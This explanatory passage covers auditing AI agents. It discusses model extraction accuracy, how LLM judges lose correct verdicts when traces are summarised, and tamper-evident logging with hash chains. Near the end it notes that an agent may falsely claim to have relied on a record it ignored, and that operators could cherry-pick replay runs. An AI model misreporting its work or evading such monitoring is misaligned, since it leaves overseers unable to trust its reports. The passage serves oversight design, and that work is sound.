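Dates in a database are unambiguous, but couriers also send messages, where dates may not be. Suppose a courier reports that another parcel, promised for 10 April, arrived on "05/04". The parcel was early if the date is British (5 April) and late if it is American (4 May). If a model converts the message into a date, it may choose the reading that fits its existing presumption. The date program would then compare the dates correctly, but its answer would rest partly on that presumption. An auditor can test the conversion separately by changing the message and checking whether the extracted date changes.

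He and colleagues measured this kind of conversion separately from the guarantee about their map. They gave models a scripted conversation among three engineers and asked the models to label each message with the right operations. The table shows the results with the most helpful prompt. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The key messages are the four that change the status of a claim or introduce a new consideration.

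| Model | F1, all 13 messages | Every label right | F1, key messages | Every label right, key messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.91 | 63% | 0.83 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 52% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 32% | 0.56 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 29% | 0.47 | 0% |

These models are old and the conversation is short, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them and the guarantee. If a model records the wrong link, the program will follow it exactly. The results also depend heavily on the text. On a benchmark of logical puzzles, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a relevant premise. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy on the kind of messages the system will receive.

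A program also can't check a claim that the model failed to extract. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) calls this the limit of its method, and reports that formatting alone could suppress the benefit for Claude Haiku 4.5. A second program may not catch many of the first one's mistakes if both extract claims in the same way, because they may miss the same claims.

Even a perfect translation can answer the wrong question. Suppose the shop had moved the promised date for order 4417 from 3 May to 7 May because of a strike. Whether the parcel was late would then depend on which promised date the customer means. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* concludes that no mechanism inside a data system can establish that a formal operation matches somebody's informal need.

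### Summarised and altered traces

An auditor may not see the original trace, because systems often show several operations as one, hide the work of a subordinate agent, or shorten old history. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects LLM judges. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks, hid some of the evidence in each of these ways, and then restored it. Seven models judged the runs, using four procedures. The table covers only verdicts that were correct on the original trace.

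| What the judge could not see | Correct verdicts lost | Lost verdicts recovered when the record was restored |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside a combined operation | 31.0% | 87.9% |
| Work by a subordinate agent | 30.9% | 86.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% | 79.8% |

A lost verdict could mean that the judge gave a wrong verdict or gave none, and giving none is often the right response to missing evidence. When operations were combined, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to assess the visible evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%.

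Restoring the record recovered 85.5% of lost verdicts overall, but the restored record doesn't account for all of that recovery. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened trace recovered 23 to 33%, restoring only the names and order of the steps recovered 34 to 54%, and restoring the full record recovered 74 to 83%. A system that shows auditors a summary should therefore keep the full record and let them open it.

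Someone may also alter a trace deliberately. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system merely logs from those that are also tamper-evident or attested, meaning that a trusted party or device vouches for them. They found no report of either protection in the descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. Without such protection, whoever runs the system could edit, shorten or reorder its log. That is acceptable when developers are debugging their own agent, but not when a customer or regulator relies on the shop's log.

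A hash chain is a common way to reveal changes. It gives each log entry $e_i$ a short fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If somebody changes "2 May" to "6 May" in an old entry, that entry's fingerprint and all the later ones change. *K-Dense BYOK* keeps its research notebook in this form. The shop could still rewrite its whole log and calculate new fingerprints, so it would have to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider regularly. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting only a trace's structure might be enough to detect missing or reordered steps without revealing private contents.

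They also warn that an attested trace can contain a wrong judgement about what supports what. A protected log would preserve a false delivery date, or an agent's claim that it relied on a record it ignored. The harness would also have to log each replay before it begins. Otherwise, the shop could run the altered version of order 4417 twenty times and log only the run in which the agent answered "on time", and the evidence would be worthless even though the hash chain was intact.
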